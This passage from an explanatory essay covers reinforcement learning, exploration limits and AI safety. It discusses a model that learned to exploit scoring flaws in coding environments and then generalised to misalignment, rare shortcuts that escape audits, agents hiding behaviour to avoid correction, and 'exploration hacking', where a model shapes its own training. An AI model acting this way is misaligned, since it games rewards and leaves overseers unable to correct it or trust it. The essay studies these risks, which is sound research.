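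If an announcement gives only the theorem, readers can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the proof easier to find or the model made many attempts, because the finished proof looks the same either way. Suppose a model finds the key idea once in 10,000 attempts and Lean can recognise a correct proof. Without further training, 30,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a proof. If reinforcement learning raised the rate to one in 100, about 300 attempts would give the same chance.

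To separate these contributions, a developer could compare the base and trained models on the same unsolved problem with equal budgets, and publish the failures as well as the successes. Disclosing how much human guidance the model received, and whether training included closely related problems, would also help. Outside researchers can't run this comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base versions of their leading models. Aaronson identifies the OpenAI system only as an internal model. Alman and Vassilevska Williams separate Claude's discovery from their own additions to the proof, but this doesn't show what each stage of Claude's training contributed.

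Search at the time of use clearly contributed to at least one follow-up result. Chan and colleagues report that two other researchers, Karingula and Lovett, used swarms of agents to help simplify the main part of the 3SUM proof.

### Shortcuts that nobody wanted

The same search for reward can strengthen behaviour that the developer doesn't want. In 2025, Anthropic studied a model that learned to exploit scoring flaws in the company's own coding training environments. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model then showed misaligned behaviour across other evaluations. Anthropic had given the model information about such exploits beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence that training can reinforce a shortcut and spread its effects than that a model can discover one unaided.

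A model can discover a behaviour without help if it makes enough attempts. If the base model uses a particular shortcut once in 10,000 rollouts, someone who reads 60 successful rollouts before training will almost certainly miss it. At that rate, a training run with as many rollouts as CANOPY's would include the shortcut about 26 times. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success in a group of rollouts, so a model can learn a behaviour that was too rare for an audit to find.

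### Two readings for safety

The limits on exploration can be read as reassuring. An agent mostly repeats and rearranges behaviour that its base model learned from human text, so people can recognise what it does and anticipate many of its mistakes. The LessWrong post partly supports this view, describing models after instruction training as cooperative and reasonably well-intentioned, provided they stay close to the situations they were trained on. But human text also contains plenty of cheating and deception, so familiar behaviour isn't necessarily safe.

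On the other reading, this restraint weakens as developers overcome more of the limits. Hints, partial credit, curricula and richer environments all help an agent do things that its base model almost never does. According to the post, the character a model acquired in earlier training can drift during heavy reinforcement learning. The post also cites randomly initialised networks that reached superhuman performance through reinforcement learning alone, so human text is not the only possible source of capable agency.

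In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict that future agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. A language model's friendly manner would be poor evidence that such agents are safe, because their motives would come mainly from the reward and not from human text. An agent could learn exactly what people want without caring about it.

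Developers now deal with unwanted behaviour by watching for it and then correcting the reward or the environment. This works as long as the agent doesn't plan around the correction. A sufficiently capable planner might treat its developers' intervention as an obstacle and hide the behaviour that would prompt it. These agents are attractive because they can make long, inventive plans that people don't anticipate, and the same ability makes this failure possible. The argument is about agents that depend on reinforcement learning far more than today's language models do, and it doesn't rule out a reward that produces genuine concern for people.

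The LessWrong post proposes a way to influence what agents become without limiting what they can achieve. It distinguishes action exploration (what a model does) from motivation exploration (why the model does it and how it sees itself). The post uses "motivations" to mean high-level internal features that shape behaviour across many situations, not feelings.

Suppose two rollouts contain the same patch, which handles only the date in the leap-day test. In one, the model reasons that the bug report is confusing and that the patch is probably what the user wants. In the other, it reasons that it has found a way to fool the test. Both rollouts get a reward of 1, so the reward gives the more benign motive no advantage. Training is likely to reinforce whichever motive is more common in the model's rollouts more strongly, and the two could lead to very different behaviour in a new situation.

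The post suggests changing the prompts used in training, filtering rollouts by their reasoning, or giving the model a way to report a faulty environment. Anthropic's research offers some support, since certain prompts used during training changed the model's behaviour elsewhere but not on the training tasks. The post calls the evidence suggestive rather than decisive because no experiment cleanly separates motives from actions. Training might also change only the reasons a model gives for its behaviour, not the actual causes.

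Training can strengthen only the behaviours a model tries, so a model that understood its situation could keep some behaviours from being strengthened by avoiding them. It could also earn high rewards in ways that reinforce its existing motives. This is known as exploration hacking, and the post cites work which found that frontier reasoning models already meet some of the requirements for it.

The evidence for the reassuring reading is strongest for short training runs on tasks that the base model already solves fairly often. It is weaker for long runs with hints and a curriculum, because the base model's rollouts are less useful for predicting what the agent will eventually try. Repeated audits for shortcuts therefore matter most when training reaches a new level of difficulty, and they should cover the agent's reasoning as well as its results.
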